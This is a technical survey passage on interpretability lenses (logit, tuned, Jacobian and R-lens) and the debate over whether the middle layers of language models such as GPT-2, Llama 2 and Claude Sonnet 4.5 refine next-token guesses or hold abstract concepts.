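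A gain can also come from a richer training signal rather than from adding an ability the plain model lacked. A real next token gives the model only one outcome to learn from, while a predicted state carries a whole distribution over outcomes, and Teoh and colleagues credit part of the improvement to this. They also found that probes predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead better from their model's final states than from a plain model's. But plain training shapes the final states for the next token alone, so probing the plain model's middle layers would make a fairer comparison.

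## Reading inner layers as guesses at the next token

Reading a plain model's middle layers doesn't always require training a probe, because the model already contains a stage that turns a state into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that stage early. It treats an intermediate state $h_i^{\ell}$ as if it were the final one:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{\ell})\big).$$

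The result is what the model would output if none of the remaining layers added anything.

A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and states of two numbers, and leaves out the normalisation. Its unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "cup", (0, 2) for "saucer" and (1, 1) for "the". Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the state. A middle state of (0.5, 0.6) gives scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33. If later layers move the state to (2, 0.5), the scores become 4, 1 and 2.5, and the probabilities become about 0.79, 0.04 and 0.18. On the iterative inference reading, the middle state is a weak guess of "saucer" that later layers correct to "cup".

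The lens can mislead even in this tiny model. Adding the same amount to both numbers of a state raises all three scores equally, and the softmax cancels equal changes, so (0.5, 0.6) and (3.5, 3.6) give identical probabilities. A layer could record this way that the scene is domestic, and later layers could use that record, but the lens's output would not change. A layer could also store its numbers in a different order. If it wrote (0.5, 2) where the final layer would write (2, 0.5), the lens would return "saucer" with probability 0.79, although the state stood for "cup".

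### What GPT-2's middle layers favoured

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 as the model processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Many early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", inner layers predicted "enormous" or "massive". After "an aut", they predicted "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor"), which later layers replaced with "oregressive". Guesses usually began as nonsense, then became words of the right part of speech or register, and then improved, though some of these phases were sometimes absent.

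One example doesn't fit gradual refinement. A prompt gave one meaning of "plasma" and then repeated the phrase that had introduced the word, so "plasma" was the obvious next token. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the lens ranked it low until the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the lens kept ranking that token unusually high for an input word. The model may have stored the word there until a late attention head copied it forward.

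The post consists of examples from one family of models, and nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only part of what the states contain.

### Feed-forward blocks that raise groups of words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined what the layers add instead of the states themselves. A feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, $\sum_k m_k v_k$. Training sets the vectors $v_k$, and the input determines only the weights $m_k$. If $e_w$ is the unembedding row for token $w$, then adding $m_k v_k$ to a state multiplies that token's probability, before rescaling, by

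$$\exp(m_k\, e_w \cdot v_k).$$

Each vector therefore has its own ranking of the vocabulary, which stays the same for every input.

Graduate students looked at the 30 top-ranked tokens for each of 280 such vectors, sampled from all layers of a small GPT-2 and of a model trained on Wikipedia. They noted any pattern that at least four tokens shared. For one GPT-2 vector, the top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The full output of a block was harder to interpret. When patterns made up of function words and punctuation were excluded, only 12% of its top tokens fitted a pattern in GPT-2 and 20% in the Wikipedia model.

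The blocks mainly raised the scores of some tokens and seldom lowered the scores of others. When a block in a larger GPT-2 moved the token the model finally predicted into first place, the ten strongest vectors each added 1.3 to that token's score on average. When a block displaced the leading token, the ten strongest vectors each changed that token's score by only 0.1 on average, so other tokens must have overtaken it.

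A vector that raises the scores of "coffee", "tea" and "soda" together could be predicting an abstract category, drinks, rather than any particular word. But it also raises "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", which are not drinks, so it could equally well be marking the text so far as about eating out. Geva and colleagues also interpret vectors from every layer using the final unembedding, so their method depends on the same assumption about format as the logit lens.

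### The tuned lens

That assumption often fails. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the plain lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar to GPT-3. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens also systematically gave some tokens a higher probability than the model's final output did. Averaged over many texts, the lens's probabilities in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's final probabilities by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

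Some of the trouble comes from a few dimensions with extreme values, which appear in some layers and not in others. Even without them, the way the remaining dimensions vary together drifts with depth. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix and offset for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}h + b_{\ell}).$$

In the toy model, a matrix that swaps the two numbers would turn (0.5, 2) back into (2, 0.5). Training adjusts only $A_{\ell}$ and $b_{\ell}$, to minimise

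$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{L}\,\Vert\,p_{\ell}^{\mathrm{tuned}}\big)\big],$$

where $p^{L}$ is the model's final output and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. The target is the model's own output, errors included, and not the token that actually follows in the text. Training therefore gives the lens no reason to learn more about language than the model has learned.

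The researchers tested models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had a much lower perplexity than the plain one, and its perplexity fell with depth. They also checked whether the lens relies on the same content as the model. For layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they found the directions that affected the lens's output most and erased them from the model's states. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more (a rank correlation of 0.89). However, erasing directions that barely affected the lens still changed the model's output a little, so the model evidently uses some content that the lens doesn't pick up.

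The lens's token scores can also carry information that has little to do with the next token. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures, asked whether a certain object was in each one, and recorded the tuned-lens scores of the top two answers, "yes" and "no", at every layer. Probes given only these scores recovered much of the scene information in the full states, including properties that the question had not mentioned.

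### Why better readings don't establish refinement

The falling perplexity is the usual evidence for iterative inference, but feature building would also cause it, in almost any deep network. In an image classifier, faces are better evidence than edges that a picture shows a person, so a readout trained on later layers will name the class more accurately, even if no layer before the last contains a guess at the class. In a language model, an early layer might represent only that "tea" and "porcelain" are present, while a middle layer combines them into "something to drink from". A lens would decode "cup" more easily from the middle layer, whether or not the model had begun to predict anything.

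The format of the guess is a better test. If every layer refines the same guess, each layer has to read the guess from where the previous layer wrote it and write the improved version in the same form, so a single lens should work at many depths. If the layers only build successive features, each layer should need its own lens.

The researchers ran this test on the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. They applied the lens trained for one layer to every other layer and recorded how much the loss increased, which they call the transfer penalty. The penalties were low between neighbouring layers and tended to grow with distance. They were higher when a lens trained on a layer with the extreme dimensions was applied to an early layer without them.

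This is a partial pass, because the layers share a format to some extent, but it changes with depth. Neighbouring states are also largely the same vector, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. A probe for the current word's part of speech might therefore transfer between neighbouring layers just as well, even though its output would not be a guess that the layers refine. The penalties would be stronger evidence if lenses for the next token transferred across more layers than probes for facts about earlier text.

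The plain logit lens is the strictest version of the test because it uses the same readout at every depth. GPT-2 does fairly well on it, while GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M do badly. The middle layers of some of these weaker performers may still share a format that the last layers convert into the output format, but we would also expect this from feature building.

An experiment on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters provides more direct evidence. It tested the argument by Jastrzębski and colleagues that each block should move the state in a direction that lowers the loss. Each layer's addition to the state pointed at least slightly in such a direction at least 95% of the time. The alignment was far greater than chance but small. Its cosine never exceeded 0.05 in size, so at most 0.25% of an addition's squared length lay along the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The layers do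 refine the prediction in this sense, but most of each addition could be doing something else.

### Common words first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe the early layers as guessing from word frequency and the later ones as refining those guesses. They ran four models on Wikipedia passages and used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked token at each layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses, and the ten tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. When the top-ranked token after the first layer was a rare one, the final prediction was almost always different.

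A lens would show this pattern even if the early layers made no guess. If a state contains nothing that helps predict the next token, the best a lens can do is output how common each token is, which its offset $b_{\ell}$ can supply without the state. The lens would then rank a common token such as "the" first every time, even though "the" makes up only 4 to 5% of the text. As the states become more informative, the top token would change more often between passages, which would look like refinement.

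Gupta and colleagues checked the lens for bias in two ways. First, they compared each token's average probability in the early layers with its average in the final output, and the two matched closely. This rules out a lens that gives common tokens too much probability overall, but a lens that output only token frequencies would also pass. Second, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top choice in the early layers. This result is harder to attribute to the lens's training, but it covers only one token.

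The plain logit lens doesn't show the pattern. In the early layers, its top-ranked tokens are mostly rare ones, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the lens's inability to decode those layers.

They also found that in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a fact three tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Choosing the first token effectively means choosing the answer, and the later tokens are easier because the model can also read the ones it has already written.

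In one experiment that didn't depend on the lens, the researchers took the model's state at the answer position of a question with the answers "positive" and "negative". They inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question with the answers A, B, C and D. The model still answered with a letter when the state was inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted at a later one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top.

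The lens results suggest that the model selects a kind of answer before a specific one, so in that respect it predicts something broader than a token. But the prompt's four worked examples already show the permitted answers, so a good description of the text so far would narrow the choice in the same way.

### English words on the way to other languages

The strict form of iterative inference has more trouble explaining cases where middle layers favour a word the model doesn't go on to write. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2, a Meta model family trained on text that was about 90% English. One task gave the model four words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word to translate, such as the French "fleur". The researchers chose answers that were single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could use the logit lens to compare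 "花" directly with "flower".

In the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. Then the probability of "flower" rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end, gaining most of its probability in the last five layers. The same happened when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. These prompts call for Chinese, so "flower" is a poor guess at the next token, but the middle layers gave it a higher probability than the correct word.

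Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training rewards turning an English-looking state into the Chinese output, which would have hidden the effect they were looking for.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work with concepts rather than translating into English and back. They suggest that the vector for the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to "花" because the model was trained on so much English. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, they measured how strongly each state aligns with the directions that affect token scores. On a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%, the figure stayed near 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English in the lens's guesses. So most of a middle state lies in directions that hardly affect the lens, like the direction in the toy model that changed no probabilities.

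### A shared concept or a bias towards English

If the lens shows a concept as the nearest tokens in the vocabulary, the language of those tokens should depend on the training data. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers favoured Chinese tokens even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced across languages, showed no clear preference. But all the models they tested, including BLOOM, represented content shared across languages. A sentence and its translation had more similar states than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers.

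The models also used representations shared across languages when generating text. Wu, Yu and colleagues added the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" to Llama 3's hidden states as it continued Spanish or Chinese text. The English pair changed the sentiment of the continuations about as well as the corresponding Spanish or Chinese pair did.

How much English appears also depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the two lenses with a method that doesn't use the vocabulary. It fits a cluster of states for each language at each layer, then matches each new state to the closest cluster. On the same exam questions, the plain lens found considerably more English than the other two methods. The tuned lens result means little here because that lens favours the output language, as Wendler and colleagues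 described, but nothing in the cluster method should favour it in the same way. With the plain lens, translation prompts that involved no English still showed a strong English signal in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya-23 and the weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

A lens can't show whether the English signal affects the output. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested this by copying states between translation runs. They chose sentences that a model translated well between one pair of languages and badly between another. They then copied the state at the last position of the prompt from the good run into the same layer of the bad run. As a control, they inserted a state from a good translation of a different sentence.

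In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, inserting states taken from translations into English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. The control worked just as well, so at this depth the inserted state supplied a language but no content. One layer later, the state from the matching sentence improved the translation, while the control made it worse. Switches between specific languages other than English worked only at around layer 24. The order was the same in two other models.

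Qian and Scherrer interpret their results as an English default that comes before the content. The inserted states came from runs whose prompts asked for English, so the early switch could partly reflect that request. But the switch comes later for other languages, which suggests that English has a special role. The experiment also tracks only the last position, and the content may have existed at earlier positions before attention moved it to the last one.

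The evidence therefore supports both a shared concept and an English bias, and suggests that the two are separate. The similarity between translations and the transfer of content between runs point to a representation that several languages share. The lens shows English words because of the training mix, because it can only show tokens in the vocabulary and, at least in these three models, because of a signal for English that carries no content.

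### Spellings as an intermediate form

Research on writing systems suggests that the intermediate form need not be a concept. *RomanLens* (2025) introduced the term "latent romanization" for words that appear in Latin letters in the inner layers before the model writes them in another script. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026), Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues looked for this effect in transliteration, where a model respells a word in a different script without translating it. When Llama 2 13B respelled the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" between layers 20 and 40, before the Devanagari characters appeared.

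These pieces spell out the sound of the word, with no reference to tigers. The sound is only slightly abstract, because it stays the same when the script changes but not when a synonym replaces the word. In transliteration, the input and output share a sound, just as they share a meaning in translation. The middle layers seem to mainly encode whatever the task keeps constant, and the lens shows it as the nearest tokens, which are often English words or Latin letters.

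Script also has its own mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues copied the outputs of five late attention heads from a run on Hindi in Devanagari into a run on the same text in Latin letters. When they did this throughout generation, the model always switched to Devanagari. They found no similarly small set of heads for switching to Latin letters, which seems to depend on small contributions from many parts of the model.

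### A description of the prompt or a forecast

A concept in the middle layers may still describe the text so far. In the translation task, "flower" is the meaning of "fleur", which is already in the prompt. The gap-filling task is better evidence of prediction, because its prompt never names the thing it describes, which people give as a gift and grow in gardens. Wu, Yu and colleagues also found better evidence when they gave 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia to Llama 3. Between layers 17 and 31, the lens favoured the English translation of the next Chinese token over the token itself. The states contained the meaning of a word that had not yet appeared, though perhaps only because the context implied it.

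In code, a model's inner layers can predict something more general than the next token. Python's `range` function takes arguments called "start" and "end", but a programmer writes actual values, such as 0 and 10. Wu, Yu and colleagues used the logit lens to read Llama 2's state just before each of 540 function arguments. From the early to the middle layers, the state was closer to the argument's name than to the value about to appear. It became closer to the value only in the final layers. The name describes the role of the next piece of text but not its wording, so this result fits the abstract prediction reading.

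However, some of the English words that the middle layers predict in code are not abstract. After a comma in a Python list, these layers ranked "and" above the next item. An English sentence might continue a list that way, but "and" gives no more information about the coming item than the comma does.

The researchers also tested whether the names affect the output. They used calls to `range` that had only an end value. At the opening bracket, they added the difference between the unembedding vectors for "start" and "end" to the state after layer 17. With the most effective strength of this addition, Llama 2 wrote a start value of 0 before the end value in up to 67% of cases. Later layers can therefore turn the name of a role into a suitable value. The intervention doesn't show how much those layers rely on such names in normal use, since the researchers chose both the direction and its strength.

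## Reading inner layers as words the model may say later

If a readout is meant to show only the next token, the "flower" in Llama 2's middle layers counts as a bad guess, because the model was about to write Chinese. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a broader readout, the Jacobian lens. It scores each token by how strongly an intermediate state tends to push the model towards writing it, now or later.

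### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the state $h_i^{\ell}$. The remaining layers carry the change to the final state at position $i$ and, through attention, to the final states at later positions. If the change is small enough, the final state at position $j$ moves by

$$\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}\,\delta .$$

The matrix of derivatives in front of $\delta$ is a Jacobian. It differs from text to text and from position to position, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over all starting positions $i$, all positions $j$ from $i$ onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining:

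$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passage},\,i,\,j\ge i}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}\right].$$

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read a state, the lens multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's own output stage:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_{\ell}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_{\ell}h)\big).$$

If $J_{\ell}$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the result is the logit lens. In the toy model, the logit lens returned "saucer" instead of "cup" when a layer stored its two numbers in reverse order. If later layers swap the numbers back, a small increase in the layer's first number produces an equal increase in the second number of the final state. The Jacobian is then the matrix that swaps the two numbers, and a lens that uses it returns "cup".

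The published code differs slightly from the formula. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 tokens of each passage because their states are atypical.

Averaging separates words the model could say from words it is about to say. For example, a direction in the middle layers might stand for spiders. A push along it would make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "spider" more likely in a quiz about animals. In a story, it may make "spider" more likely several sentences later. A Jacobian from the question about legs would link the direction to "eight". When Jacobians are averaged over a thousand unrelated passages, that link nearly vanishes because few of the passages ask about legs, while the link to "spider" remains because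 it recurs across passages. The lens therefore labels a direction with the word that direction most often promotes, which may not be the best description of what it stands for.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26.

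### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it uses anything in the state that helps predict that output. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most. For a question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. It had learned to infer the answer from clues in the state, like a probe that solves the task itself.

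They then tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the concepts best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last, recovering almost none of the concepts in the passages that evoke an unnamed concept and in the rhyming couplets, where the next token at the position they examined was a full stop or a line break.

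The tuned lens best matched the model's next-token probabilities at every depth, while the Jacobian lens did worse than even the plain logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the Jacobian lens's poorer match as a strength, because the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best expose the computation behind it.

Gupta and colleagues found that early layers guess common words. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens comes from the tuned lens's offset, which doesn't depend on what the state contains. Gupta and colleagues studied other models, but this result makes it more likely that many of the early guesses they found came from the lens rather than the layers.

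### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. Four measures change near layers 38 and 92. The first is how often the lens's top tokens include the model's own next token. The second is kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. The third is persistence, which is how often a token that tops the list at one position also tops it at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions. The fourth is dimensionality, which is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the lens's token directions.

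| Measure | Up to about 38% | About 38% to 92% | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token match | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| Kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence across positions | Near chance | Peaks | Falls back towards chance |
| Dimensionality | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

They call the middle band a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which many brain processes share a small store of information, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences. They call the last band "motor" because it drives the immediate output.

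The persistence result is evidence against the idea that middle layers mainly guess the next token. Such guesses should change at almost every position, but the middle layers keep ranking the same words near the top from one position to the next. A description of the topic would persist too, so the result doesn't distinguish feature building from abstract prediction.

All four measures rely on the lens, and a lens that worked badly in early layers could create the first boundary by itself. One experiment avoids this problem. The researchers completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' embeddings. They gradually changed the proportions and recorded where the resulting state lay between the states for each country alone. In early layers, the state moved smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close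 to one country's state and then switched abruptly to the other's. The network therefore does change at that depth, at least in how it treats an ambiguous word.

### Intermediate results that change the answer

Arithmetic gives the clearest view of the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answers correctly without writing any steps. None of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appear among the lens's top tokens in the first third of the network, and then all three rise together. Their ranks diverge around layer 71, with 21 reaching first place, 42 following about eight layers later, and 49 getting there only in the final layers. Copying states between runs confirmed that the values affect the calculation at these depths.

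The order of 21 and 42 shows that they are steps towards the answer, whereas on the strict version of iterative inference they would be wrong guesses at it. They aren't predictions of later text either, since the model never writes them.

To test whether the model uses such steps, the researchers swap two concepts inside a state. Each token has its own direction in the lens, given by its row of $W_UJ_{\ell}$. Let $V$ hold the directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ for "spider" and "ant", let $V^{+}$ be its pseudoinverse, and let $c = V^{+}h$ be the amounts of the two in the state. If $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts, the new state is

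$$\tilde{h} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

The swap leaves everything at right angles to the two directions unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the answer matching the replacement became the model's first choice 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

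Swaps of the hidden step, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, such as "8". This counts against the possibility that the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8". If it did, swapping the animals would also swap the numbers, and both kinds of swap should work at the same depth. The difference in depth also counts against the possibility that "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a general direction for capitals, so that the model could add the two without working in steps.

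The model also uses the same direction to answer many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" as the model processed prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word was already weak in the lens, so the model may represent small numbers in some other form.

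The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so a different kind of representation might work just as well. To check, the researchers built a vector for each hidden step without the lens, by averaging states over prompts that imply the step and subtracting the average over all hidden steps. They split each vector into a part that a few lens directions can reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the matching answer in 61% of 90 questions, against 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had passed through those directions in later layers.

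### A planned rhyme

In these experiments, the hidden concept is a step towards the next token. Rhymes let researchers test whether the inner layers also hold content about text further ahead, as other researchers had already found by tracing circuits. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

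This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, because the representation affects both the later word and the word that leads up to it. But the representation still predicts one particular word, and the swap is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens across poems. A poet also has to choose the rhyme early to write a sensible line, while ordinary prose seldom requires choosing a word that early.

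### What the model predicts without these words

The swaps matter much less when the model only has to continue a text. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without naming the language, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's inner layers throughout the question that followed. When asked to name the language, the model now said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when a French sentence had been inserted. Across eight passages, the name of the passage's language appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so the researchers couldn't tell from its presence whether the model was using it.

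Sometimes the model uses information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of uniform length, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked the model for the line length, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

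An experiment on grammar tests abstract prediction most directly. The researchers gave the model a passage that called for an adjective, along with one of two questions. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the top ten at three positions. The model evidently anticipates an adjective in both cases, but it puts that expectation into a form it could name only if the task requires it. The lens can therefore miss an abstract prediction that the model relies on.

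### How little of the state the lens covers

The token directions outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of points that can be reproduced by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. In the middle band, about 25 directions are typically active above chance. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the states, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

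The 10% figure means that a list of lens words leaves most of the state undescribed. *J-Space* points out that it doesn't mean the concepts take up 10% of the dimensions or contain 10% of the information. A few large, constant components can dominate a state's variance while giving the model little information. A high place on the list also doesn't guarantee that a word belongs to J-space. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's place in the readout and its amount in the J-space decomposition. That amount was exactly zero in 90.9% of the states.

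The lens can also label states only with single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words, and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee and colleagues made a version for longer words by averaging states just before each word in passages written to lead up to it. This version finds "photosynthesis" where the original finds "phot", but like the tuned lens, which is built similarly, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. Other groups combine existing directions. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the directions for words of certainty from those for words of doubt. Pushing models' states along the resulting direction makes the models hesitate on easy questions.

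To test how much the model depends on these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers. In the widest band, this cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. On ordinary text, it changed the predictions much less at most positions. The model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging sentiment or grammar, but its translations, summaries and poetry became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on arithmetic word problems fell less when it wrote out its working.

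The experiment did not remove any token that was among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so it left early guesses at the next token in place and mainly tested the other words. Most ordinary predictions don't seem to need those other words. The exceptions include predictions that depend on the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist. In these cases, the model stayed fluent but gave a more generic continuation. The middle layers do hold abstract content that matters for the next token here, but that content describes the text so far.

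### Tests on other models

On the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. In a test with 60 prompts, it ranked the model's next token lower at all 11 layers. On the next larger GPT-2, it did better than the logit lens at only one of 23 layers, by a single rank. The Jacobian lens for that larger model was fitted on only 30 passages, but a lack of data probably doesn't explain the failure. Refitting it on 150 passages changed little, and on Sonnet 4.5 ten passages were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other lenses at finding hidden concepts.

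The choice of measure probably explains why the Jacobian lens did worse at matching the next token on GPT-2. It also did worse on this measure on Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The results for tokens further ahead are more informative. At one layer, the Jacobian lens also did worse on the tokens two to five places ahead, where its average over later positions might have helped. What it finds in such a small model doesn't predict the next few words well.

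By contrast, when scored on hidden concepts, the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens even on a small model of 0.8 billion parameters, according to the tutorial *The Jacobian lens*. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, it scores only 0.039 on the rhymes and 0.053 on the passages that evoke an unnamed concept, so neither lens detects much in those two tests.

Larger open models reproduce more of the original findings. In Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, a lens made from 25 passages also reveals hidden steps. On some two-step questions, though, swapping the answer works about as well as swapping the hidden step, which weakens the argument from depth for those prompts. Qwen's vocabulary also includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". These rank high after ambiguous lines, for example at an unexpected line break, and "song" or "poem" follows soon after. Pushing the states away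 from those tokens made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. This preliminary result suggests that some middle-layer words describe what the model is doing with the text, rather than facts about the text or guesses at its continuation.

Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, challenge the first of the three bands. They suspected that errors build up as the derivative passes back through many layers. R-lens holds some nonlinear factors constant when computing the derivative, such as the scale used in normalisation, but leaves the model's own computation unchanged. In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, and the original lens shows it by layer 14. After "Michael Jordan", R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4 instead of layer 20.

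The new lens had no advantage on the smallest models Blank and colleagues tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On nearly all the models, removing the new lens's directions for the hidden concepts reduced accuracy more than removing the original lens's directions, so the early words aren't just a by-product of the new calculation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the change affects which directions stand out but doesn't introduce a new vocabulary or output space.

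The first third of a network therefore does contain nameable concepts, and the boundary at 38% may be partly due to the original lens. These early words are also weak evidence that the model is forecasting, since a word like "basketball" is unlikely to directly follow "Jordan". The model seems to look up facts about a person as soon as the name appears, and a later position can then fetch whichever fact is relevant. Like pre-caching, this helps with later tokens, but the fact describes someone already mentioned.

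Petrowitsch and colleagues describe another variant, the J++-lens, which averages the derivatives separately for groups of similar states and weights the groups so that the lens finds the hidden steps of practice problems. Fitting the lens this way makes it a better tool, but it also makes the lens's success on similar problems weaker evidence about how the model works.

### Is a word the model could say a prediction?

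A score in the Jacobian lens reflects what a state would tend to make the model say if the context called for it. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by adding the direction for "lightning" to a user's message that asked the model whether it could detect an implanted thought. The model named lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to say what the thought was.

If we judge words by how the model uses them, "fight" in the couplet is a prediction, but "spider" in the question about legs is not. The model needs "spider" to get the right answer, "8", but never writes the word. The lens lists both kinds of word in the same way, so we can't tell from a high score alone which kind a word is.

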